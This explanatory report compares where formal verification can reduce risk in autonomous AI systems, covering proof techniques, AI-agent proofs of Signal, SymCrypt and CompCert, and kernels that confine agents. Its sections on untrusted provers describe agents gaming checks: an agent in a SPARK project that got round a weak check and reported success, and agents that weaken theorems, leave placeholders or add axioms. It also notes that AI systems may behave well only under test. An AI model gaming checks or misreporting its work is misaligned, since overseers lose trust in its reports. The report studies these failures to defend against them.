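# Where formal verification can reduce risk in autonomous AI systems: application areas compared by risk reduction, tractability and cost

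## What formal verification proves and how the areas are judged

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property, usually with a computer checking every step. Engineers have used it on operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code. Interest in using it on AI has grown because AI agents (systems that choose and carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one) now write software, operate other programs and help control vehicles and industrial equipment. Unlike a test, a proof can also cover situations nobody has tried, provided its assumptions hold.

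Every proof of this kind needs a formal specification, which states in a language with exact meaning what the system must or must never do. It also needs a model of the system and its environment, and a checker that accepts only valid reasoning.

### Specification, model and checker

Take a function that sorts a list of numbers. The obvious specification is that the output is in order: no element is larger than the one after it. A function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. The proof would be valid and worthless. So the specification must add that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. For every list $x$:

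$$\text{ordered}(\text{sort}(x)) \;\wedge\; \text{permutation}(\text{sort}(x),\,x)$$

This is the usual definition of correct sorting, but it omits speed. A function that tries every arrangement of the list until it finds an ordered one satisfies the formula, yet on a list of thirty items it could run for longer than the age of the universe. If speed matters, the specification must also include a limit on running time.

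Serious projects face the same problem. In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. One of the main theorems, reproduced in kirancodes' *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte gives back the original data. On its own, that theorem would also be true of a compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged. The project has further proofs about the compression format, which narrow the gap, and the agents' version also passed the library's test suite, according to a talk by Lean (2026), the organisation that develops the language.

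The environment model can be wrong even when the specification is right. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) recalls the well-known case of informal correctness proofs of binary search that treated integers as unbounded. The reasoning was sound under that assumption, but in many programming languages an integer has a largest value, and a sum that exceeds it wraps round to a wrong number. For a program, the environment model describes the processor, the memory and whatever inputs an attacker can send. For a car, it has to describe roads, weather and other drivers, and most of the difficulty in the physical applications comes from modelling conditions like these.

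The checker is the most dependable part. It only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, not find the proof, so it can be a small program even when the proof is very long. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes an extremely long proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from November 2026, with roughly 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any person could read. The non-profit behind Lean ran the proof through the checker and declared full confidence in it. Programmers have also written independent versions of Lean's checker in several languages, since the same bug is unlikely to affect all of them.

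### The main techniques

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is software in which a person or an AI writes a proof and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks it. Proof assistants have the widest reach of the techniques here, because they can handle almost any property that mathematics can express, over infinitely many inputs. The obstacle used to be labour. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Andronick and colleagues reported a proof that a small operating-system kernel, 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler, matches its specification. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4, estimates that the design, implementation and proof took about 25 person-years in total, much of it spent on new research and tools, and that a repeat would take fewer than ten. AI has since reduced the labour needed. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026),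 AI agents produced about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof for cryptographic code, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of verified code.

Model checking automatically searches all reachable states of a model for one that breaks a property. If such a state exists, the tool returns the steps that lead to it, which are often more useful to an engineer than a proof. Nobody has to write a proof, but engineers must build the model and make it small enough for the search to finish. Thirty on-off switches have about a billion combined states, and each further switch doubles the number. Engineers therefore tend to check a simplified design, such as a protocol with three servers instead of three hundred, and the result holds for that design but not necessarily for the full one. The technique suits protocols and control logic better than long programs that handle a lot of data.

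An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, arrays and similar data can be made true. A verification tool translates "this code breaks its contract" into such a formula and uses the solver to look for values that satisfy it. If no such values exist, the contract holds. For example, the solver finds no counterexample to the claim that $x + 1$ is greater than $x$ over ordinary integers, but over signed 8-bit integers it returns $x = 127$, because adding one gives $-128$. The programmer still has to supply each function's contract and, for each loop, an invariant, meaning a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The solver fills in the reasoning between them, so this method normally takes less labour than a proof assistant. AI can now do much of the programmer's remaining work. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic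 Libraries* (2026) describes a system that, given the top-level contracts and a library of trusted facts, completed the verification of a production library in 11.4 hours for $466.99 in model fees. However, solvers rely on heuristics, so they may run out of time on a true statement or fail to repeat a proof they once found.

A runtime monitor is a component that checks each action or state during operation and blocks or replaces whatever breaks a rule. The main controller can be opaque, since the proof covers the monitor and what happens after it intervenes. Stopping is not always safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can simply disable the controller of a moving car. Such systems need a simple backup controller with its own safety proof. The monitor and backup are both small, which limits the work of verifying them, but proving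 that they work together is awkward. The proof must show that the monitor intervenes early enough for the backup to reach safety from every state in which it could take over. The monitor can also only enforce rules that it can evaluate in time from the data it receives.

### Tests, proofs and the trusted base

A test only samples a system's behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without one, and the usual 95 per cent confidence takes about three million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues are more concerned that conditions change, a problem that more test miles do not solve. Other drivers may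 behave more aggressively once they are used to automated cars. An attacker looks for the inputs that the testers missed, and an AI system that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test.

The lean-zip experiment, reported on kirancodes, is about the cleanest available comparison of verification and testing, because the tester wasn't told that the program was verified. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation from the code and had a Claude agent attack it by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to try to make it crash. After nearly 106 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of the program that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. That code used a size from the file's header without checking it and tried to allocate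 more memory than the machine had. The other was in Lean's own runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24 + n$, and for the largest possible $n$ that sum wrapped round to 23, so the program would read a huge amount of data into a tiny space.

A clean fuzzing run is weak evidence by itself. A 156-byte file, the size that triggered both bugs, can take $2^{1248}$ forms, and the 106 million tested are a negligible fraction of them. The result is persuasive because all the failures were outside what the proofs covered.

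The runtime belonged to the proof's trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold for the real system: the specification, the environment model, the proof checker, the hardware and any unproved components. A trusted base can be far smaller than the proof that depends on it. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, Google DeepMind's 2026 verification of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol has about 6.5 million lines of proof and about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust, so reviewers can concentrate on those 26,000 lines. Further work can also shrink the base. The original seL4 proof assumed a correct compiler. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, users no longer need to trust the compiler or linker, but they must still trust hand-written assembly, boot code and cache handling.

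The trusted base can also grow by accident. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem. Lean allows a proof to settle a question by compiling and running code, and for one text-handling function the compiled version gave a different answer from the logical definition. That contradiction made it possible to prove any statement. The bug was not in the kernel, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. But an author who uses this shortcut adds the whole compiler to the trusted base. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and the list for this proof included the extra assumption about the compiler.

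### Guaranteed safe AI

The ideas so far come from ordinary software engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how these ideas might extend to AI systems in general, in a framework called "guaranteed safe AI" that has three components. A world model (an environment model in the sense used above) describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

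Proving that an autonomous system is safe requires a world model, unlike proving that a sorting function is correct. Sorting is a relation between input and output, so a proof about it only has to cover the program. "No one comes to harm" is a claim about outcomes, so proving it requires some account of how the system's outputs affect people. The account can be incomplete: it may describe a driver as someone who could take any action from a given range, without predicting which, as long as the proof holds for every action in that range.

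Dalrymple and colleagues do not insist on absolute proof. A guarantee may also be an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, or an estimate of such a limit that converges on the right value as the computation runs longer. They grade each component on a scale by how much safety it would give if it worked:

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
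| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models, learned and tested, or fully audited by experts | Models proved faithful to the laws of physics (4); a specification that holds in every possible world (5) |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None, human judges' intuitions, or plain language that an AI interprets | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3); logic that relies on neural networks for some concepts (4); AI-written parts that humans audit (5) | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety (6); everything humans might want (7) |
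| Verifier (0–10) | None, or various kinds of test | Fuzzing, and searches that would cover every input given unlimited time | A known limit on what remains uncovered (8); a sound bound on the probability of failure, including proof that it is zero (9); the same, short enough for a person to read (10) |

Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The scales are useful mainly because a system can rate high on one and low on another. A level 9 proof that uses a level 1 world model is rigorous, but it only establishes a result about a simulator. Most existing proofs about deployed systems combine a very strong verifier with a specification at about level 3, which covers a few limited properties that someone could write down. Their grading of world models is less convincing. They place hand-written models, such as those for aircraft controllers,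 at level 4 or 5, but level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is faithful to physics, which hand-written models don't come with. Level 3, which means audited by experts, seems to describe most of them better.

The framework also gives a simple way to include doubt about the world model in the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and a proof covers $n$ steps. Then the system meets its specification in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. With $\epsilon$ at one in a million, the guarantee is about 96.5 per cent per hour, which is far too low for a car. At one in a billion, the probability not covered by the guarantee falls to about 0.004 per cent. The value of $\epsilon$ has to come from measurement rather than proof, so the framework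 still needs the testing evidence it set out to improve on, but for a much narrower purpose.

The framework has had some influence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings and also build a symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. This is still a research programme without a working system, and critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model or specification for a general-purpose assistant. Dalrymple and colleagues present the approach as one part of a portfolio that includes testing, and they expect narrow successes to be useful even if the ambitious versions fail.

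### Where a proof can attach

"Verified AI" can mean several different things, depending on which part of an autonomous system the proof is about.

A proof may be about the learned model itself, a trained neural network. It might show that the network's output stays within limits for every input in some range. This is the most direct kind of proof and the hardest to scale, and nobody has a specification to prove for most of what large networks do. One alternative is to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as conventional code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* illustrates how far this might go with the example of a physicist who can write down a rocket-steering algorithm she has discovered, but not how she recognises her mother.

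A proof about the surrounding software covers the operating system, the isolation between programs or the network filter that confines the agent. It does not depend on how the model works or what its goals are, so it still holds when the model is replaced. But it does not cover how the agent uses the access it has been given. An agent with legitimate access to a database can ruin the database without breaking any isolation property.

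Proofs can also cover the actions an agent requests. A gate between the agent and its tools checks each request against a formal rule, and the proof shows that the gate blocks every request that breaks the rule. The gate therefore protects only against actions the rule forbids. For example, a limit on the size of each payment does not stop an agent from making a hundred payments just below the limit, unless another rule limits the total.

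Finally, a proof can accompany the code or designs that an AI system produces, as with lean-zip. The user then does not need to trust the AI, because the checker applies the same test to every proof, however unreliable its author. That advantage shrinks if the same AI also writes the specification. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* quotes Swarat Chaudhuri of Google DeepMind, who compares this to taking an exam you wrote yourself. In the Signal project, human experts reviewed every specification.

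One system can use several of these at once, and it may be possible to prove something about the whole system even when it isn't possible for one of its parts. For example, nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every image, but "the car does not hit anything while its sensors are accurate to within half a metre" is precise enough to try to prove.

### Risk reduction, tractability and cost

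Risk reduction is the expected harm that a proof would prevent. It depends on how often and how badly a system fails, what share of those failures the proved property rules out, and how many of them testing and existing safeguards would have caught anyway. Even a correct proof scores low if the component it covers rarely fails, or if the component is dangerous but most accidents happen for reasons outside the specification.

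Tractability depends on whether current methods can state the desired property and prove it. Computer Things gives the example of "leftpad", a function that adds characters to the front of a text until it reaches a given width. Several people have proved that their versions output the right number of characters, but users want the text to line up on the screen, and with some Hebrew characters it does not. Proving that property would mean reasoning about fonts and the Unicode standard, whose core specification runs to 1,243 pages. A property such as "never give harmful advice" would be far harder still. Among the easier targets, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. Agents that write proofs for a few dollars a line make proving much easier, but they help less with stating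 the property, because people still have to decide what they want and check that the formula expresses it.

Cost is the money and labour needed to obtain a proof and keep it valid. The fair measure is the extra cost over building the same system without a proof. *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016), a blog post from the seL4 team, puts the full cost of the seL4 kernel at under $400 per line and says that a comparable kernel without proofs had cost a third to a half as much. The proof therefore accounted for at most about $270 per line. AI agents now verify cryptographic routines for a few dollars per line, roughly a hundredth of that, but the comparison is loose because the agents had mature tools, while the people who verified seL4 were working on a kernel and inventing their tools as they went.

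Cost estimates can easily leave out maintenance. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code that an engineer at the toolmaker AdaCore had proved correct seven years earlier. The code had not changed and was still correct, but the newest version of the prover could no longer confirm it. He estimated that the repair would take several days of focused work, and eventually handed it to an AI agent. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost per system to fall over time, as each new AI system reuses existing specifications and tools. That is plausible where the specification stays the same, as it does for a compression format, but much less so where the rules or the surroundings keep changing. How much harm a proof must prevent to justify its cost is a question for the comparison of the areas.

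For each case, the following sections give the property proved, the assumptions behind it, the size of the system, the effort the proof took and the failures it doesn't cover. Size matters because a method that works on a thousand lines of code may be useless on a million. The failures a proof doesn't cover are often the hardest of these to find, because the people who publish it have little reason to dwell on them. In lean-zip's case, it took an outsider with a fuzzer to find them.

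## Security-critical code proved by AI agents

AI agents have written some of their largest proofs about cryptographic code. This code suits them because it is short compared with the systems that rely on it, its mathematics rarely changes, and a published standard often states exactly what each routine must output. Mistakes in it are also harmful and hard to spot. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* points out that one arithmetic slip or missing bounds check can undermine a sound design, and that deployed code looks little like the algorithm in the standard because programmers have rewritten it for speed and for particular processors.

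The most ambitious project so far is Google DeepMind's verification of part of the Signal messaging protocol, published in November 2026. DeepMind hasn't disclosed the cost, so evidence on cost has to come from other projects.

### What DeepMind proved about Signal

The Signal protocol encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. Signal's app and Google Messages use it, and WhatsApp's encryption is based on it. Signal publishes a reference implementation, a software library called libsignal.

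A conversation starts with a handshake called PQXDH. It gives the two devices a shared secret even if the recipient's device is offline, because that device has already left the necessary public keys on a server. After that, a mechanism called the Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys. In much simplified form, each device computes the next key from the current one and then deletes the current one:

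$$k_{i+1} = H(k_i,\, s_i)$$

The function $H$ is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, so someone who steals $k_{10}$ cannot recover $k_9$, and earlier messages stay secret. This property is called forward secrecy. The other input, $s_i$, is a secret that the devices refresh from time to time through a new key exchange. A thief who has lost access to the device by then doesn't learn the new value and cannot compute later keys, which is called post-compromise security. The ratchet does not protect against a thief who still has access, because they learn the new value too.

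*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of both properties, as well as authentication and handshake secrecy, for libsignal's unmodified code. Most earlier proofs about cryptographic protocols covered only the design, and implementing a sound design often introduces bugs. DeepMind's proofs extend to the compiled program, the instructions that the processor runs, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate them.

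ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describe the main steps:

1. Agents wrote a Lean description of the machine. It defines what each instruction does on AArch64, the type of processor in most phones, how memory and system calls behave, and how a Linux process runs.
2. Researchers and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one.
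3. Agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon model wrote the proofs. About 1.2 million lines of Lean deal with the reasoning behind the protocol, and 5.3 million show that the instructions in the binary behave as the specification requires. The framework accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification.
4. Agents audited the result and flagged about 1 per cent of the codebase for people to review.

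The verification took four weeks. More than four fifths of the proof text dealt with machine instructions rather than cryptography, which helps explain why human teams had usually verified only the design. The line counts are otherwise not very informative. The summary of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines", less than half the paper's figure.

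The 1 per cent is less reassuring than it sounds. It comes to about 65,000 lines if "the codebase" means the Lean development, and the agents chose which lines to flag. Their choice does not matter for proofs, because the kernel rejects bad ones whether or not anyone flags them. But an unflagged mistake could do harm in the 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that people have to trust, because the kernel may not catch it.

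The security theorems are of two kinds, and they deal with different attackers. A symbolic proof treats encryption as a perfect box. The attacker can read, block and forge any message on the network, but can open a box only with its key. This is enough to catch logical mistakes, such as a device accepting a key without checking whose it is. A computational proof is more realistic. The attacker may run any algorithm that finishes in a reasonable time, and the theorem limits its chance of success. Such theorems typically look something like this:

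$$\text{Adv}_{\text{protocol}} \;\le\; q \cdot \left(\text{Adv}_{\text{key exchange}} + \text{Adv}_{\text{encryption}}\right)$$

Each $\text{Adv}$ measures how much better than guessing an attacker can do, and $q$ grows with the number of sessions. If the key exchange and the encryption are hard to break, so is the protocol. Nobody knows how to prove that the key exchange and the encryption are hard to break, so this is an assumption.

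According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, all against attackers with ordinary computers. Signal adopted the new handshake mainly to resist quantum attacks, but DeepMind's proof that the handshake stays secret from a future attacker with a quantum computer is symbolic, which is a more idealised kind of proof.

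### What the Signal proof leaves out

DeepMind verified a small command-line program, linked to libsignal, that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. The proof doesn't cover group chats, the phone apps or the rest of the library. It doesn't cover WhatsApp's software either, because a proof about one binary doesn't carry over to a different program that follows the same protocol. Press accounts disagree about this scope. Tom's Hardware calls the result a "complete formal proof" of the code behind Signal's encryption, and ETV Bharat's headline extends it to WhatsApp. EconoTimes gives a narrower account that fits the technical details better.

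The proof also leaves out key generation, although every guarantee depends on the attacker being unable to guess the keys. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* cites a 2008 case in which the Debian Linux distribution had to repair its version of the OpenSSL cryptographic library because its random numbers were predictable. Keys made with that version were guessable, however sound the protocol that used them. Libnanews adds that low-level cryptographic components appear in the proof only as contracts and assumptions, so their results are assumed to be correct.

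DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it verified. That could mean that the code is good or that the specification is too weak to expose a bug, like the earlier sorting specification that a function returning an empty list could satisfy. To test the specification, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into copies of the program. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the program violated a symbolic security theorem. This is much better evidence than a failure to find a proof, which might only mean that the agents weren't good enough. But two bugs are a small sample, and people who write specifications for a library may well know its past bugs. Bugs they had never seen would be a harder test.

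DeepMind did the work free of charge as a research project and has not disclosed its cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. The Signal Foundation had already worked on verifying parts of the code, which gave DeepMind a head start. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes one such effort, in which the company proved properties of the core of SPQR, the post-quantum part of the Triple Ratchet. Those proofs run automatically when Signal's engineers change the code and raise an error if a change breaks an invariant or could make the program crash.

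DeepMind's proof will probably be harder to keep valid than Cryspen's because it covers one particular binary, and a small source change or a new compiler version can change many of that binary's instructions. Agents could redo the affected parts, but Signal releases new versions of libsignal more often than once every four weeks, so it matters how much of the proof the agents can reuse.

Signal Shot, which Lean presented in June 2026 as a "public moonshot" to verify Signal, is working on the same code. Its first stage covers PQXDH and SPQR and formalises the abstract protocols, the attackers and the security properties, according to slides from the Beneficial AI Foundation, a non-profit that works on verified software. DeepMind has published its specifications and proofs, so Signal Shot may be able to reuse some of them or check them against its own. Independent specifications of the same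 protocol would be valuable because two groups are less likely to leave out the same thing.

### What other proofs by AI agents cost

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* covers part of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. Microsoft is moving the library from C to Rust, a programming language whose compiler enforces strict rules on which part of a program may change a piece of data at any moment. The tool Aeneas relies on those rules to translate Rust code into mathematical functions in Lean. For example, a routine that overwrites a number in memory becomes a function that takes the old number and returns the new one. The proof then doesn't need a step to check whether another part of the program is using the same memory.

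Agents wrote the proofs that these cryptographic functions match the published standards and never crash. The functions include SHA-3, which computes a short fingerprint of any data, and ML-KEM, a key exchange designed to resist quantum computers. The project has 16,700 lines of Rust and 237,000 lines of Lean, or about 14 lines of Lean for each line of Rust. It estimated a cost of a "few dollars" per line of Rust. At three dollars per line, the total would be about $50,000. That is less than a specialist's annual salary in many countries, but specialists still had to design and review the formal versions of the standards and of special processor instructions.

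The SymCrypt proofs are about the translated code, so Aeneas and the Rust compiler must still be trusted. The proofs also don't show that the code takes the same time to run whatever the key, which matters because an attacker may be able to work out the key from small differences in timing.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes a far cheaper system, CryptoProver. Its work on curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve arithmetic that libsignal uses, took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in model fees. An earlier effort on the same library reportedly took three people five months, but this comparison overstates the agents' advantage because CryptoProver began with the top-level contracts and a library of trusted facts. In a first verification, much of the work is deciding what the contracts should be and which facts are safe to assume.

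The result may still be useful for Signal. DeepMind's proof assumes that low-level cryptographic routines meet their contracts, and verifying a library like this one could replace such an assumption with a proof. Someone would still have to show that the two projects' definitions of "correct" match, and that the compiled library behaves like its source.

The largest of these projects concerns a compiler. CompCert translates C into assembly code and comes with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning. Whenever it turns a C program $p$ into assembly $a$, and $p$ contains none of the errors for which the C language leaves the result undefined:

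$$\text{behaviours}(a) \subseteq \text{behaviours}(p)$$

With a verified compiler such as CompCert, people can prove properties of source code and rely on them in the compiled program, instead of verifying every binary as DeepMind did. CompCert compiles C, so it would not help with SymCrypt's Rust code. Its first verified version had 42,000 lines in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, and took about three person-years spread over five years.

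Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *CompCert4Lean* that one expert, directing many agents in parallel, moved the verified core of a recent version of CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The 149,000 lines of Rocq became 392,000 lines of Lean, including comments and blank lines. The agents completed all 4,908 proof obligations on the project's list. They used at least 83.5 billion tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The total is a poor guide to the price because about 94 per cent of the input was cached from earlier processing, and providers usually charge much less for cached text.

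The expert sent 1,071 messages, most of them about organising the work. Only three gave technical direction, and an agent had to correct one of those.

| Project | What the agents verified | Reported effort | What existed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | One program linked to libsignal | Four weeks; cost undisclosed | Earlier proofs about parts of the code |
| SymCrypt | 16,700 lines of Rust | A few dollars per line | Published standards |
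| curve25519-dalek | A production library | 11.4 hours; $466.99 | Top-level contracts and trusted facts |
| CompCert in Lean | A compiler with 149,000 lines of Rocq | About six weeks; one expert; at least 83.5 billion tokens | A complete proof in Rocq |

These figures don't give a single price per line. Porting a proof is much easier than finding it, because somebody has already chosen the definitions and proved the theorems. The agents also have a working argument to follow, even if its details depend on the original proof assistant.

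Still, the CompCert project offers some evidence that agents can also write new proofs. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make the compiler's output faster without breaking the correctness theorem. Working alone, it designed three new optimisations and proved them correct. On 29 small programs, the compiled code took 11.7 per cent less time to run than the original CompCert's. Compilation took about twice as long, but the Lean version was already about that slow before the new optimisations. A parallel attempt in Rocq reduced the running time by only 2.3 per cent and added no new optimisation with its own proof. One attempt in each system is weak evidence about whether Lean is better than Rocq.

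Lean's June talk describes a project closer to a first proof. Ilya Sergey, of the National University of Singapore, formalised and verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. The borrow checker enforces rules about data access similar to Rust's. The project produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days. Without AI it would have taken an estimated five to six months, or about four to five times as long. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies. He used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, so the gain may now be larger. Even so, a four- to fivefold speedup is a more sensible expectation for new work than the speedup implied by 11.4 hours against five months.

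### How an untrusted prover can cheat

Like lean-zip, these projects don't require trusting the AI that wrote the proof. In Lean, a theorem is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. Lean's kernel works out the expression's type and compares it with the theorem. If the proof is wrong, the types don't match and the kernel rejects it. Without a proof, a reviewer may approve AI-written code that only looks right.

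But the kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) notes that a successful check in Lean establishes correctness only relative to the statement and whatever the proof depends on.

The CompCert port came close to a large failure of this kind. Agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements and left most of the proofs for later. The first audit found 1,091 statements that had compiled but had become simply "True", which takes one step to prove. Without the audit, the agents could have "proved" them immediately, making the project look further along than it was.

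That audit was the first of eleven broad rounds of review in which Wang and colleagues had agents compare the translated statements with the originals. Review and repair took about 59 per cent of all the tokens, more than twice the share used for automated proof writing. Wang and colleagues think in hindsight that fewer rounds might have been enough, because the last problem with wide consequences turned up in the third. Some faults survived all eleven rounds, including one in a theorem about floating-point numbers that had lost two of its assumptions in translation, which made it false. The agents working on the proof found a counterexample, and the team repaired the statement.

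That fault was fairly easy to find because a false theorem has no proof, so someone eventually asks why the agents are stuck. But an error that makes a theorem too weak also makes it easier to prove, so nobody has a reason to look at it again.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a project in which AI coding agents wrote and verified security software that runs directly on hardware, without an operating system. They used SPARK, a version of the Ada language whose tools turn a program and its contracts into proof obligations. The paper gives two examples of defects that remained after the code was proved.

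The first defect was in an encoder for post-quantum cryptography that worked for only one parameter set. Post-quantum schemes usually have several parameter sets with different levels of security, and an encoder may have to pack its numbers into a different number of bits for each. The proof passed, so the specification cannot have required correct output for every parameter set. A stronger specification would state the correct encoding for all permitted parameter sets and be checked against the published standard.

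The other defect was a key derivation with two elements in the wrong order, which passed every proof obligation. A key derivation turns a shared secret into the keys that a program uses, for example one for sending and one for receiving. Two swapped keys can have the right length and cause no memory errors, so a specification that covers only length and memory safety will accept them. Ordinary tests can miss the mistake too, because two programs running the same faulty code may communicate with each other correctly and fail only with other software. To catch it, the specification must define the position of each value, or the tests must compare the output with known correct values.

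The SPARK project's checking also failed when an agent got round a weak check and reported success. The agent need not have intended to deceive anyone, since an agent told to make a check pass will sometimes find a way to do so without doing the work. For example, SPARK lets programmers exclude parts of a program from analysis, so if a script only counted unproved obligations, an agent could improve its score by excluding difficult parts. The remedy is to keep the check outside the agent's control and have it confirm what the agent proved as well as whether the tool reported success.

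According to *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), an agent that can't finish a Lean proof may leave a placeholder, quietly edit the theorem or assume the goal as a new axiom, and all three can compile. The study therefore applied five checks after every run. Three were mechanical, including one that uses Lean to list the axioms a proof depends on and rejects any that the benchmark didn't already allow. The other two were meant to catch proofs that passed the mechanical checks but weren't genuine. The system in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* also keeps the agent in an isolated workspace and, for some tasks, uses a separate program to compare the finished theorem with the original.

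Such checks can largely settle whether the agent proved the theorem it was given. People still have to read the theorem, every definition it uses and the list of assumptions, and look for what is missing. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 130 hours to read the 26,000 trusted lines in the Signal project. That is manageable, but the reader must understand both cryptography and Lean. AI reviewers can help, as they did with CompCert, though they may overlook the same problems as the agents that wrote the specification.

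### Risk reduction, tractability and cost

For established cryptographic libraries, proofs probably reduce risk by a moderate amount. Experts had studied Signal's code for years, and DeepMind found nothing new in it. An attacker who wants someone's messages can also break into the phone or trick its owner, which no proof about the protocol prevents. But a flaw in a shared library affects everyone who uses it, and *The Prover Is the Judge* notes that frontier models already find exploitable vulnerabilities.

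The benefit should be larger for new code that AI agents write, because it has no such record of use and review. Agents can also write it faster than people can read it. If the code encrypts messages or controls who can log in, proving that it meets a carefully reviewed specification could prevent serious harm.

Code is highly tractable to verify where a published standard specifies what it must do, as with SHA-3 or ML-KEM. Protocol security is harder to prove because someone has to describe the attacker and choose which losses count as a breach, but the Signal project shows that it is now feasible for selected parts of a real product. ETV Bharat reports that DeepMind's researchers suggest medical-device firmware and power-grid software as later targets. Proving that such software follows its specification may be just as practical, but proving that it keeps a patient or a grid safe would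 also require a model of the patient or the grid.

Model fees look low enough that they should rarely determine whether a proof is worth attempting. They range from a few hundred dollars, when the contracts and supporting facts already exist, to perhaps tens of thousands for a library like the verified part of SymCrypt. Expert time is the larger expense, and it recurs whenever the specification changes. Nobody outside DeepMind knows what the Signal proof cost, and knowing that would not tell us what it costs to keep the proof valid. A useful test would be to update libsignal, rebuild the program and publish how many hours and tokens the agents need to restore the proof.

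## Kernels and networks that confine AI agents

Proofs about the code an agent writes do not restrict the agent itself. The agent runs on a machine that holds other programs and data and usually has a network connection. The main barrier between the agent and the rest of that machine is the kernel, the part of the operating system that has full control of the hardware. Other programs run in a restricted mode and can use only the memory and devices the kernel gives them, so one mistake in the kernel can undo every restriction.

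Mainstream operating systems leave plenty of room for mistakes. Heiser (2026), in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics*, says they contain tens of millions of lines of code and cites about ten critical exploits a year for Linux. AI models are also getting better at finding flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, relays a claim by Anthropic, the developer of Claude Mythos Preview, that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. Finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it from inside a restricted environment, but even as a developer's claim about its own model, the report is a good reason not to rely on an ordinary kernel to confine an agent with such abilities.

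### What the seL4 proofs establish

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it contains only the functions that need full control of the hardware. File systems, device drivers and network software run outside it as ordinary programs. That keeps the kernel to between 10,000 and 12,000 lines today. Size matters a great deal, because verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, according to Heiser. A specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work.

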